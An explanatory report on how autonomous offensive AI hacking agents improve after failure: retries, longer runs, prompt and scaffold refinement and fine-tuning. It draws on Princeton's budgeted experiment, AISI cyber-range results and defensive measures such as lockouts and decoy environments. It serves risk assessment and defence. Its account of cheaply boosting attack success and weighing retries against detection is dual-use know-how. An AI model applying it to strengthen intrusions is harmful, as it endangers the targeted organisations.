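# Which adaptation mechanisms make autonomous offensive AI agents dangerous

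## What adaptation means for an attacking agent

An offensive AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools for attacking computer systems. The model reads a goal and writes a command. The program executes the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads before it writes the next command. The agent is autonomous to the extent that nobody picks its individual steps. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents in general as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Both criminals and security staff testing their own employers' networks can use offensive agents.

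Attacks often fail at first. Adaptation is whatever changes after the failure, and it takes four forms. The first is in-context learning, in which the agent continues the same run using what it has read so far. A run is one attempt, from a fresh start to success or the end of the budget. The second is a retry-and-search loop, in which the operator launches many runs and keeps whatever succeeds. Third, someone can change the scaffold, the program around the model that supplies its tools, memory, planning steps and division of work. Fourth, the operator can fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

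Developers and governments usually test a model at one point in time, with one scaffold and one budget, while an attacker can keep improving the agent afterwards. This can be cheap. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised an agent's success on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40 percent for under $36 of computing.

### Practice targets and the signal of success

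Most published measurements come from capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), which human security students also use for practice. The solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and recover a hidden string, the flag. The tasks range in difficulty from problems set for high-school competitions to ones that nearly every competing team fails to solve. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a range called The Last Ones with 32 milestones on the way to the final objective.

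A flag also serves as a verifier, a signal that lets the agent or its operator reliably check whether an attempt worked. Wei and colleagues argue that hacking is well suited to automated improvement because such signals are common in it, such as whether the intruder has got into the database. The signal helps more on some tasks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) let six models submit answers repeatedly, with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. None of the study's five test sets concerned hacking, and on three of them feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success. Real intrusions also provide less complete signals than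 flags do, since an intruder can see that a password worked but may be unable to tell whether a defender has noticed.

A resettable target is one that an agent can attack repeatedly from the same starting state. A program copied to the attacker's own machine is resettable, but a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords is not. Wei and colleagues call these two kinds of environment non-stateful and stateful, and they make the strict assumption that an attacker gets only one run against a stateful one. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary who wants the largest total profit from many victims and cares little about any one of them. Such an attacker doesn't need to reset a target because it can try the next organisation instead.

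### One failed attempt, four responses

Suppose an agent has to recover a flag from a practice server. It concludes that one component has a certain weakness, acts on that conclusion and gets an error message.

Under in-context learning, the run continues after an error. The error message is now part of the text that the model reads before its next command, and a capable model drops the mistaken idea and looks elsewhere. But a model can read only so much text at once (its context window), and Anthropic reports that recall gets less accurate as the window fills. Many scaffolds therefore use compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier part of the run and continues from the summary, which may omit a detail that matters later. An agent can also get stuck. Wei and colleagues used an open-weight model from 2024 (one that anyone can download, run and fine-tune) and saw their agent issue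 the same command over and over, in which case a longer run helps little.

A retry-and-search loop discards each failed run. The operator resets the server and starts the agent from scratch, and the new run may begin with a different guess because a model's output varies by chance. In the pure form of the loop, neither the operator nor the agent learns from the error message, and the operator benefits only by keeping the run that works.

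McFadyen and colleagues gave models a fixed token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write, and compared one run that used all of it with ten shorter runs that shared it. Splitting the budget raised the share of solved questions from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, and from 66 to 72 percent on TerminalBench, whose command-line tasks are more like hacking. Newer models gained less from the split, and on a small set of mathematics problems three of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Learning within a run seems to be providing some of the gains that used to come from restarting, though six models are weak evidence for a trend.

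To change the scaffold, somebody has to work out why the run failed. For example, the tool that displays the server's replies may have cut the error message short, so the agent never saw the useful half. Fixing the tool helps every later run, on this server and on others. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey from 2026, describes such changes as typically fast and reversible, because the weights stay fixed. They still take effort, and according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two weeks of concentrated experiments on a leading model's scaffold raised its score on the institute's hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

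Fine-tuning needs more data than one failed run. The operator collects records of many runs on similar tasks, uses the verifier to select some of them, and trains the model to act more as it did in those. Wei and colleagues trained the model only on successful runs, 33 in total, so under their method the failed attempt on the practice server would contribute nothing. Much of the work comes before and after training, because the operator has to assemble practice tasks and then test repeatedly whether the new weights perform better than the old ones.

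The four responses leave different things behind.

| Mechanism | Where the lesson sits | How long it lasts | Which other agents get it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | In the text of the current run | Until the run ends or a summary drops it | None | Tokens for every further step |
| Retry-and-search loop | Nowhere; the operator keeps the successful run | The result stays useful while the target stays the same | None, unless the operator passes the result on | A whole run each time, and a target that allows it |
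| Scaffold change | In code, tools, instructions and saved notes | Until someone changes it again | Any agent that runs a copy | Skilled work or automated search, then little per use |
| Fine-tuning | In the weights | As long as anyone keeps those weights | Every agent that runs on them | Practice tasks, training computation and testing |

### Counting repeated runs

Evaluators summarise repeated runs with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds. The usual estimate comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The evaluator makes n runs, where n is at least k, counts the c runs that succeed, and computes

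pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k runs drawn at random from the n are all failures. Say that 3 runs out of 12 succeed. There are C(12, 5) = 792 ways to draw five runs, and C(9, 5) = 126 of these draws contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or about 0.84. A single run succeeds only a quarter of the time.

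Chen and colleagues show that taking that quarter as the true chance and computing 1 − 0.75⁵, which is 0.76, gives an estimate that is too low on average. Their own formula can mislead when n is small. With the same 12 runs, it puts pass@10 at exactly 1 because only nine runs failed and any ten must include a success, but this doesn't mean the agent is certain to succeed within ten new attempts.

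Evaluators average an agent's results across a set of tasks, but the average score from one run per task does not show how much retrying would help. If p is the chance that one run solves a given task, then pass@k, the score with k runs per task, is one minus the average of (1−p)^k across tasks, as *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) sets out. Suppose an agent scores 25 percent on each of two sets of tasks with one run per task. In the first set, every task has p = 0.25, and five runs raise the score to 76 percent. In the second, the agent always solves a quarter of the tasks and never solves the rest, so the score stays at 25 percent after five runs because retrying does not help on tasks the agent has no chance of solving.

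The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. This assumption fails if the agent reads notes from its earlier failures or if the target changes between runs. Evaluators can then report only the share of tasks that the agent actually solved within k attempts.

Finally, pass@k reflects an operator's success only if the operator can pick out the run that worked. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters in programming, using an early OpenAI code model. The model solved 37.7 percent of problems with one try each. With a hundred tries per problem, it solved 77.5 percent when tests selected the answer, but only 44.5 percent when the selected answer was the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability. An attacker without a verifier gains much less from repeated tries than pass@k suggests.

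### Where the categories run together

Working agents combine the four mechanisms, most commonly by keeping a file of notes. Anthropic describes agents that write notes outside the context window and read them back later. One agent playing a Pokémon game kept maps and a record of which attacks worked against which opponents, and used them to resume after its context was cleared. Likewise, an attacking agent that writes down which component proved sound can still use that observation after its context is cleared, and so can other agents with access to the file.

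A practical test for such cases is what would remain if the operator ended the run and cleared the context. If nothing would, the agent was learning in context. If a file or a tool would remain, the scaffold has changed, even though in-context learning produced the change. Surveys draw the lines somewhat differently. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) divides an agent into model, context, tools and architecture, and puts both memory and the prompt under context. But it also separates change during a task from change between tasks, and counts an agent as self-evolving only if the change persists. Persistence is the more useful distinction for judging danger because it determines whether the next target faces a better attacker.

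Retrying can also involve changing the scaffold. In one method that Wei and colleagues tried, the model reads the record of its failed run and rewrites the opening instructions for the next. The operator still launches run after run, but each retry now starts with instructions based on the previous failure.

An agent can also rewrite its own scaffold, which *SIA* (2026) defines as the agent's fixed code, as opposed to anything the model writes. That definition no longer applies when the model writes the code, as in *CyberEvolver* (2026), where a hacking agent revises itself after failed runs. In such cases, whether the operator had to supply any skill matters more than who made the change.

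One observation fits none of the four. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, reports that one model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had already made against the same target. The advantage came from the target's partly compromised state, since the later model's weights and scaffold took nothing from the earlier model. Defenders who clean up an intrusion incompletely may leave the next agent the same advantage, and evaluators who forget to reset a target will record a success that relied partly on another agent's work.

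### The ability a model has at release

All four mechanisms build on what a model can already do, and that starting level has risen fast. AISI reports that the best models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and about 50 percent by late 2025. Much of that rise came from training before release. Such training also changes the model's weights, but it does not count as adaptation here because the developer does it before any attacker has failed. It is the main confound in comparisons over time.

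The RAND study shows how the confound arises. In 2025, its researchers gave people a set of CTFs, up to eight hours and the chatbots available that August, and the participants almost never solved the harder challenges. In 2026, the researchers gave the same CTFs to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. This is strong evidence that the barrier for novices has fallen, but weak evidence about adaptation, because the model was newer, an agent scaffold had replaced a chat window, and software had taken over most of the work from a person. The result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

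A clean comparison of scaffolds has to hold computation constant, because a new scaffold may work simply by making the model think for longer. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested an instruction that had a coding agent stop and report its difficulties while it worked through puzzle environments. The version with reports used more computation than the plain version in every comparison. On one of the two test sets, the scaffold variants ranked in the same order by score as by computation used. Extra computation may explain part of the gain, though an agent that gets further also has more opportunity to use computation.

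A model's ability at release also affects how much adaptation can achieve. On AISI's CTFs, McFadyen and colleagues found that later models solved more tasks, especially hard ones, and solved them more reliably across runs. Part of the improvement in a new model is therefore that it makes better use of a large budget. An experiment on last year's model may understate how much long runs help today and overstate how much restarts help.

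### Six questions for every case

Experiments, incidents and company threat reports measure different things, and few of them measure adaptation directly. Six questions make them comparable.

1. How large is the gain? The baseline matters, and so does the unit: a rise from 20 to 30 percent is ten percentage points, or an improvement of half. A test that agents have nearly exhausted leaves no room for a gain to show, and Sperisen and colleagues think CTFs may be approaching that state.

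2. What money and skill does it need? Zhuo and colleagues point out that cheap attempts make low success rates profitable. If an attempt costs one dollar and a success brings in a thousand, one success in a thousand attempts covers the bill. Skill is a separate barrier. Anyone can pay for a longer run, but fewer people can train a model.

3. Does it work on a live, defended target? CTFs and most ranges have no defenders who react. Lockouts and blocked addresses hit retrying hardest. They also hurt an agent that learns in context, because it cannot take back a false step. An attacker who improved the scaffold or the weights beforehand, on practice systems, arrives with the gain already in hand.

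4. Does it last and spread? The attacker pays again at each new target for a lesson that disappeared with the run. A good tool or a set of weights costs its maker once, and others can copy it.

5. Can a developer withhold it? A company that hosts its model can watch how customers use it, cap their budgets, close accounts and decline to offer fine-tuning. As Zhuo and colleagues stress, none of this binds someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Scaffolds are ordinary software that outsiders can write for either kind of model. In-context learning comes with the model, and a developer could hardly remove it without making the product useless for honest work.

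6. Would ordinary evaluations see it? Wei and colleagues went through seven earlier evaluations of hacking ability, including reports on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Five used repeated runs and two varied how long a run could last. None let the agent refine its prompt between runs, train on its own successes or search for a better workflow.

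## The Princeton test of five kinds of adaptation at one compute budget

Wei and colleagues, most of whom work at Princeton University, ran the tests that those seven evaluations left out. They took one agent, gave an imagined attacker a small fixed amount of computing, and measured how much the agent improved under five changes: more runs, longer runs, rewriting the prompt after a failed run, training the model on its own successful runs, and searching for a better workflow (the sequence in which the agent plans, reasons and uses its tools). Because the starting model, the tasks and the budget stayed the same, the results come close to a direct comparison of the mechanisms.

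### The agent, the tasks and the budget

The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model from 2024. It ran in a scaffold that researchers at New York University had written for CTFs, for up to 20 turns per run. A turn is one reply from the model plus the result of any command in it. The tasks came from InterCode CTF, a set of 100 exercises from a competition for high-school students. Ten were unsolvable, mostly because they relied on servers that no longer existed. The Princeton researchers split the other 90 into 54 for development and 36 for testing, balanced by difficulty. The unchanged agent solved a test task in a single run 58 percent of the time.

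The budget was eight GPU hours, equivalent to eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. This cost less than $36 at Amazon's cloud prices. The attacker could not use a stronger model, human hints or outside data. *The “Bubble” of Risk* links this design to negligence law, which considers whether a harm was foreseeable. Unlike a single test score, a curve of improvement against cost shows how easily someone could make a harmful modification.

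The best of the five changes produced a relative gain of more than 40 percent, from 58 percent to about 81 percent, or 23 percentage points.

### What each change did

The paper's counts of unsolved test tasks give the clearest view of the individual changes.

| Change | Test tasks left unsolved, of 36 | What eight GPU hours allow |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run of 20 turns) | 15.1 or 16.2, depending on the batch of runs | |
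| More runs | 7.0 after ten tries | 33 tries |
| Longer runs | 15.1 in one run of 30 turns | 5 tries at 50 turns |
| Prompt refinement | 6.7 after ten tries | 15 tries |
| Self-training | 16.8 in one run | The training, then 3 tries |
| Workflow refinement | 13.2 in one run | A short search, then 3 tries |

In the first row, the unchanged agent left 15.1 tasks unsolved in one batch of runs and 16.2 in another, presumably by chance, so differences of about one task deserve little weight.

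More runs helped a lot at first. The second try solved 3.6 tasks that the first had missed, while the tenth added only 0.3. To describe such diminishing returns, Wei and colleagues use a formula from earlier research on repeated sampling, which amounts to

pass@k ≈ exp(−a · k^(−b))

with a and b positive. Every doubling of k shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, so the score approaches 1 in ever smaller steps.

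Longer runs helped less. Raising the limit from 10 turns to 20 and then 30 cut the unsolved tasks per run from 18.7 to 16.2 and 15.1. Raising it beyond 40, to as many as 80, brought no further gain. One reason was that the agent got stuck. In one run with a 60-turn limit, it began repeating itself at the fifth turn and continued until the limit. Longer runs also produced more replies that the scaffold couldn't parse, which accounted for 0.6 failed tasks at 10 turns and 3.7 at 30.

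Prompt refinement produced the largest gain of the five at eight GPU hours, and it was the only change that used the records of failed runs. Before each new try, the model added advice to the task description based on the latest failure and its own earlier advice. A refined try took about twice as much compute as a plain one, so the budget covered 15 refined tries or 33 plain ones.

Refinement beat plain retrying by only a small margin. After five tries, refinement had left 8.0 tasks unsolved and plain retrying 8.9. After ten, the gap was 0.3 of a task. Reading the failures seems to have sped up the search more than it made new tasks solvable. The experiment also did not test changing the prompt between tries without reference to the failed run, so some of the benefit could have come from varying the prompt rather than from the advice in it.

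Self-training used only the 33 successes from one run at each of the 54 development tasks, so its weak result gives no evidence about fine-tuning on failed attempts. The model also practised only on tasks it could already solve at least sometimes. The researchers adapted an earlier method, *STaR*, but left out the stage that gives the model hints on problems it got wrong, because they assumed an attacker with no outside help.

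The training results are hard to interpret, but any gain on a single try was small. According to the paper's curves, the model trained for five passes over the data beat the original on the test tasks at every number of tries. But the count of unsolved tasks in a single run was slightly higher after training, at 16.8 after five passes and 16.6 after ten, compared with 16.2 before.

The evidence for a loss of variety is clearer. After ten passes, the model did better on a single try at the development tasks, but its score over many tries fell on both the development and test tasks. The number of test tasks it failed by repeating itself rose from 0.9 to 1.8. A retry-and-search loop depends on runs that differ, so training that makes a model more consistent can make retrying less useful.

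In workflow refinement, the same model proposed new workflows, guided only by the scores of earlier ones on the development tasks. After two rounds, the number of unsolved test tasks fell from 16.2 to 13.2, the largest reduction in the table for a single run. Nine rounds did no better, at 13.4. The model could learn little from a score about why a workflow failed, and the results varied a lot from round to round.

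### Computing spent before and during the attack

Wei and colleagues distinguish deployment-time compute, which the attacker uses while working on a target, from adaptation-time compute, which the attacker uses beforehand to improve the agent. More runs, longer runs and prompt refinement use deployment-time compute, while self-training and workflow refinement mainly use adaptation-time compute.

A budget of eight GPU hours leaves little room for preparation. For self-training, collecting the runs took 1.7 GPU hours, training took 4.3 and testing the result took 1.1, which left only 0.9 for retries. In the workflow search, inventing a new workflow took 0.06 GPU hours per round and scoring workflows on the development tasks took 2, so nearly all the compute went to checking whether a change had helped.

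This method counts all the preparation against a single set of 36 tasks. At the study's prices, collecting the runs and training on them cost about $27, or less than three cents per target if spread across a thousand targets. So the low ranking of self-training and workflow refinement partly reflects the assumption that the attacker has few targets.

The attacker also needs something to practise on. Wei and colleagues suppose that the attacker gathers information about the target and then builds an imitation of it. In their experiment, the development and test tasks came from the same school competition, so they probably resembled each other more than an attacker's imitation would resemble a company's network. Practice could therefore help less in a real attack.

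### When a failed try can end the attack

The 40 percent gain requires a target that the attacker can reset, because prompt refinement, the top method on such targets, needs a fresh start after every failure. Plain retrying does too. An attacker who gets only one run can use neither, which leaves longer runs, self-training and workflow refinement. Of these, workflow refinement solved the most tasks by the counts above, about 63 percent against 58 percent for runs of 30 turns. That lead is only two tasks, so the order is uncertain.

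Most real targets fall between one try and unlimited free tries. A simple model, with assumed numbers, shows how quickly detection changes the value of retrying. Suppose each try has a 10 percent chance of success. Ten free tries then succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. Now suppose that every failed try also carries a 20 percent chance that the defender shuts the attacker out for good. Write p for the chance that a try succeeds, d for the chance that a failure leads to a shutout, and S for the chance that the attacker eventually gets in. The attacker either succeeds at once, or fails, escapes the shutout and is back in the same position:

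S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, and therefore S = p / (p + d(1 − p))

With p at 0.1 and d at 0.2, S is 0.1/0.28, or about 36 percent, and more tries cannot raise it. The first ten tries provide 34 of those 36 percentage points, so an attacker with a large budget has almost no advantage over one with a small budget.

| Chance of success per try | Chance of getting in if 5% of failures lead to a shutout | If 20% do | If 50% do | If all do |
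|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 36% | 18% | 10% |
| 20% | 83% | 56% | 33% | 20% |
| 40% | 93% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

The last column is the strict one-try case in Wei and colleagues' paper. Their other case, in which failures cost nothing, would put every row at 100 percent, given enough tries. Between these cases, a higher success rate per try raises an agent's eventual chance of getting in beyond what extra tries alone could achieve. At a 20 percent shutout rate, doubling the success rate per try from 10 to 20 percent raises that chance from 36 to 56 percent. Stealth helps almost as much, since halving the shutout rate instead raises the chance to 53 percent.

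Learning from failure keeps some of its value under these conditions if the attacker survives the failure. An agent with a 10 percent chance of breaking in on its first try and a 20 percent chance on every later try eventually succeeds 50 percent of the time. If it had learned the same lesson on a practice system beforehand, it would succeed 56 percent of the time. With ten tries that carried no risk, learning the lesson early would add only about one percentage point.

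The model treats p and d as constant, which overstates the attacker's chances if defenders grow more alert after each failure. It also covers only one target at a time. With these numbers, an attacker makes an average of 3.6 tries per target before getting in or being shut out, and one try in ten succeeds, the same rate as without detection. For a criminal with a large supply of similar victims, shutouts protect many of those victims without reducing successes per try. They do create other problems for the criminal, such as having to replace blocked accounts and addresses.

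The value of d depends on the defender. Limits on password guessing are standard, and NIST, the US standards agency, requires login systems that follow its guidelines to restrict failed attempts. Other activity may go unnoticed. For *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI staff let agents attack a staging copy of their own research platform, with the same defences as the live one. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system picked up some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials, the sort of trace a retry loop leaves. An alert leads to a shutout only if somebody or something acts on it.

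Defenders can also use detection to corrupt the attacker's verifier. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a router sends all further requests from a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the application. In the experiments with this deception, every confirmed exploit landed on the copy, and no real target was compromised. The attacker either keeps retrying or stops because it has wrongly registered success, and in both cases the run its operator keeps is useless.

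Some defences lower agents' chance of success without blocking any of them completely. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five agents with limited access to a machine could keep that access through restarts and other disruptions. Each agent had three tries at each of 128 tasks. The agents succeeded on 19 to 41 percent of tasks with the operating environment's own security controls off, and on 5.5 to 13.3 percent with them on. The blocked agents mostly repeated the same commands with minor variations, often because they mistook a policy refusal for an ordinary error. So 2026 models still repeat failed steps, as Qwen2.5 did, at least where the system gives no useful explanation for the refusal.

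### What a small model and school exercises can support

The Princeton agent solved few of the harder tasks. In single runs of 20 turns, it failed on average 37.4 of the 40 tasks in Cybench, which come from professional-level and other open competitions, and 193.5 of 200 in a set from New York University's annual contest. Raising the turn limit from 10 to 30 let it solve fewer than two more of those 200. The researchers tested prompt refinement, self-training and workflow refinement only on the school-level tasks, so the study can't show whether any of them would help with problems well beyond the agent's ability.

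Some of the gains came from fixing formatting errors. The unchanged agent failed 2.9 test tasks per run because its replies were in the wrong format. The refined workflow eliminated these failures, and its total improvement was 3.0 tasks. The close match is partly a coincidence, because other kinds of failure rose and fell. A model that rarely makes formatting errors would gain less from a workflow that prevents them. Retrying also recovered most of the tasks lost to bad formatting, but few of those on which the agent had got stuck.

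The test set is also small, with only 36 tasks, so each task is worth 2.8 percentage points. The paper's confidence intervals reflect variation between runs but not variation from the choice of tasks. For a score near 80 percent, that choice alone adds a standard error of up to seven points. This makes the order of the closely matched methods doubtful, but it doesn't threaten the broad finding that retrying with little compute raises a weak agent's score on easy, resettable tasks.

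Later work has superseded the Princeton result on longer runs. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security-testing company Irregular, reports that earlier models plateaued quickly, as the Princeton agent had, but that models released since November 2025 made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual in the field. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models in their CTF data were still improving at 50 million. A run at that limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the Princeton budget would now pay for three or four such runs.

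Later results also show diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further point takes more tokens than the last. Retries and longer runs also still compete for the same budget. On TerminalBench, the set of command-line tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short runs overtook one long run only once the total budget reached between 5 and 10 million tokens. Below that, the short runs ended before they had made useful progress. The best division of a budget therefore depends on its size, and a ranking made at eight GPU hours may not apply at eighty.

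Other researchers also compare agents by cost. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measures how many Cybench challenges each model solves within a given spending cap, and applies the same approach to defensive work, in which agents investigate records of past attacks. Spending was less closely tied to success in the defensive investigations, where DeepSeek v4 Flash, for example, gained little from a higher cap. If that pattern holds for other models, cheap computing helps attackers who have clear success signals more than it helps the analysts who investigate them.

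The school-level tasks would now be of little use for measuring the best models. AISI reports that in its narrow cyber suite, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026, succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks, which would take a human expert up to 12 hours. Attackers can modify open-weight models, which AISI put 6 to 10 months behind frontier models in 2025. It found a narrower gap in early 2026 but warned that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

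No later result in this group repeats all five changes on a current model. Researchers now pursue the two open questions about failed runs separately, through agents that revise themselves after failures, as in *CyberEvolver*, and through larger training studies such as CTF-Dojo.

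## What longer runs add in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

The Princeton agent gained nothing from running past 40 turns. AISI has since given stronger models much longer runs on harder targets and published how far they got at each level of spending. It has also tested several generations of models in much the same way, which helps show how much of the rise in scores came from longer runs and how much from better models.

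### The exercises and the ranges

AISI sorts its CTFs into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Each task tests a narrow skill, such as attacking a website, breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at expert tasks.

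In The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to a small company network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the agent must map the network, steal credentials and use them to move between machines. AISI estimates that the 32 steps would take a person 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It is shorter than The Last Ones but has been harder for models. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

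Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI worked on the range for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI planted a weak path for models to find in the earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, whose network follows many recommended defensive practices.

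None of the three ranges has active defenders. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also lack common defensive software, and neither penalizes an agent for actions that would set off an alert. AISI therefore draws no conclusion about whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

### What an agent has to learn during a run

An agent in a range has to use its own discoveries. A password found on the second machine may unlock the ninth hours later, and an agent that has lost track of it must steal it again or find another way in. When a command fails, the agent has to judge whether the whole approach is wrong or only that command. If it breaks something, such as a connection that later steps need, it has to notice and repair the damage. AISI and Irregular report that models before November 2025 struggled to keep track of their situation, recover from failures and plan far ahead.

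Token budgets can make runs look longer than they are, because the count includes everything the model reads, and the model re-reads its whole context before each command. Suppose every step adds 2,000 tokens to the context. The first step uses 2,000 tokens, the second uses 4,000, and the first 50 together use 2.55 million. In their main experiments, McFadyen and colleagues had the agent summarise its context at 130,000 tokens. At that setting, the first summary would come after 65 steps and about 4.3 million tokens. A budget of 100 million tokens, the most that AISI allows in The Last Ones, would allow roughly 1,500 steps and more than 20 summaries, if the summaries are short. The agent benefits from such a budget only if each summary keeps the information the agent will need later.

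### The same model with a larger budget

McFadyen and colleagues analysed five runs by each of five models on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. They counted a model as levelled off if, near the limit, its progress was growing by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off, probably because it lacked some ability that the next steps required. Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at a high score.

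AISI had previously reported that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, based on ten runs of an earlier checkpoint (a version of the model saved during development). The newer checkpoint may have made its gains sooner, leaving less room to improve late in the run, but with only five runs, the difference could be due to chance.

An agent's score can rise with its budget even if the agent isn't learning. Part of the rise comes from doing more work, since a 32-step attack needs many commands even if nothing goes wrong. A longer run also gives the agent time for more guesses, as several short runs would.

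AISI's CTF results offer some evidence that continuing a run is better than restarting it, apparently because the agent's earlier work is useful. AISI ran the agent five times on each task. The agent solved about 8 percent of tasks only with the larger budget of 50 million tokens per run. On these tasks, all five runs failed to find the flag within their first 10 million tokens, using up to 50 million in total, but at least one succeeded when allowed to continue. However, the five extended runs could use 250 million tokens in total, so a fair test would compare them with 25 new runs of 10 million tokens each.

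Average scores cannot replace that test. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. An operator could instead split the 50 million tokens into 25 short runs. Those would solve 72 percent of the tasks if every task had the same 5 percent chance per run, but only 5 percent if the model always solved one task in 20 and never the others. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones, but left the hacking tests out of that comparison. Restarting also has a disadvantage in a range that it lacks in a small exercise, because the new run has to repeat every step the old one had completed.

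Longer runs help much less on some other kinds of work. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, scores rose by an average of 0.3 percentage points. They suggest that extra computation helps when a task gives the model chances to search, revise and check its work. A network attack offers many of these chances, because most commands return some information about the target.

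### A better model with the same budget

On The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens per run, the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months older, averaged 16, a difference of 19 percent of the range's steps. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that a newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Comparing two checkpoints of one model nearly isolates the effect of training, but ten attempts each are few. If the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37 percent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more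 likely.

Retrying could have made up for the older checkpoint's lower success rate, but only on a target that can be reset between runs. The older checkpoint succeeded in three of ten runs. From that result, the pass@k formula gives a 71 percent chance that at least one of three runs succeeds, compared with 60 percent for a single run of the newer checkpoint.

AISI's reports sometimes give different scores for the same model. AISI also published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April 2026. Digital Today gives the CTF scores from that report, and gentic.news gives GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones.

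| Model | Test | Result | When AISI reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | Expert CTFs | 73% | April 2026, report on Mythos Preview |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | Expert CTFs | 68.6% | 30 April 2026, report on GPT-5.5 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
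| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | Expert CTFs | 71.4% | 30 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 30 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No successes | December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | December 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

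The two CTF scores for Mythos Preview come from the same checkpoint, so the set of tasks or runs must have changed between the reports. Differences of a few points between models at this tier therefore mean little, as does GPT-5.5's one extra success on The Last Ones.

### Long runs on a hardened network

On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, a difference too large for chance to explain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's missing twelfth run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

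AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found routes that nobody had planted, without human help. Constantin adds that they formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This is the clearest case in AISI's results of in-context learning supporting a whole attack, because the agents had to discover the route as they went. An operator who kept one of those tools for the next target would also have an improved scaffold.

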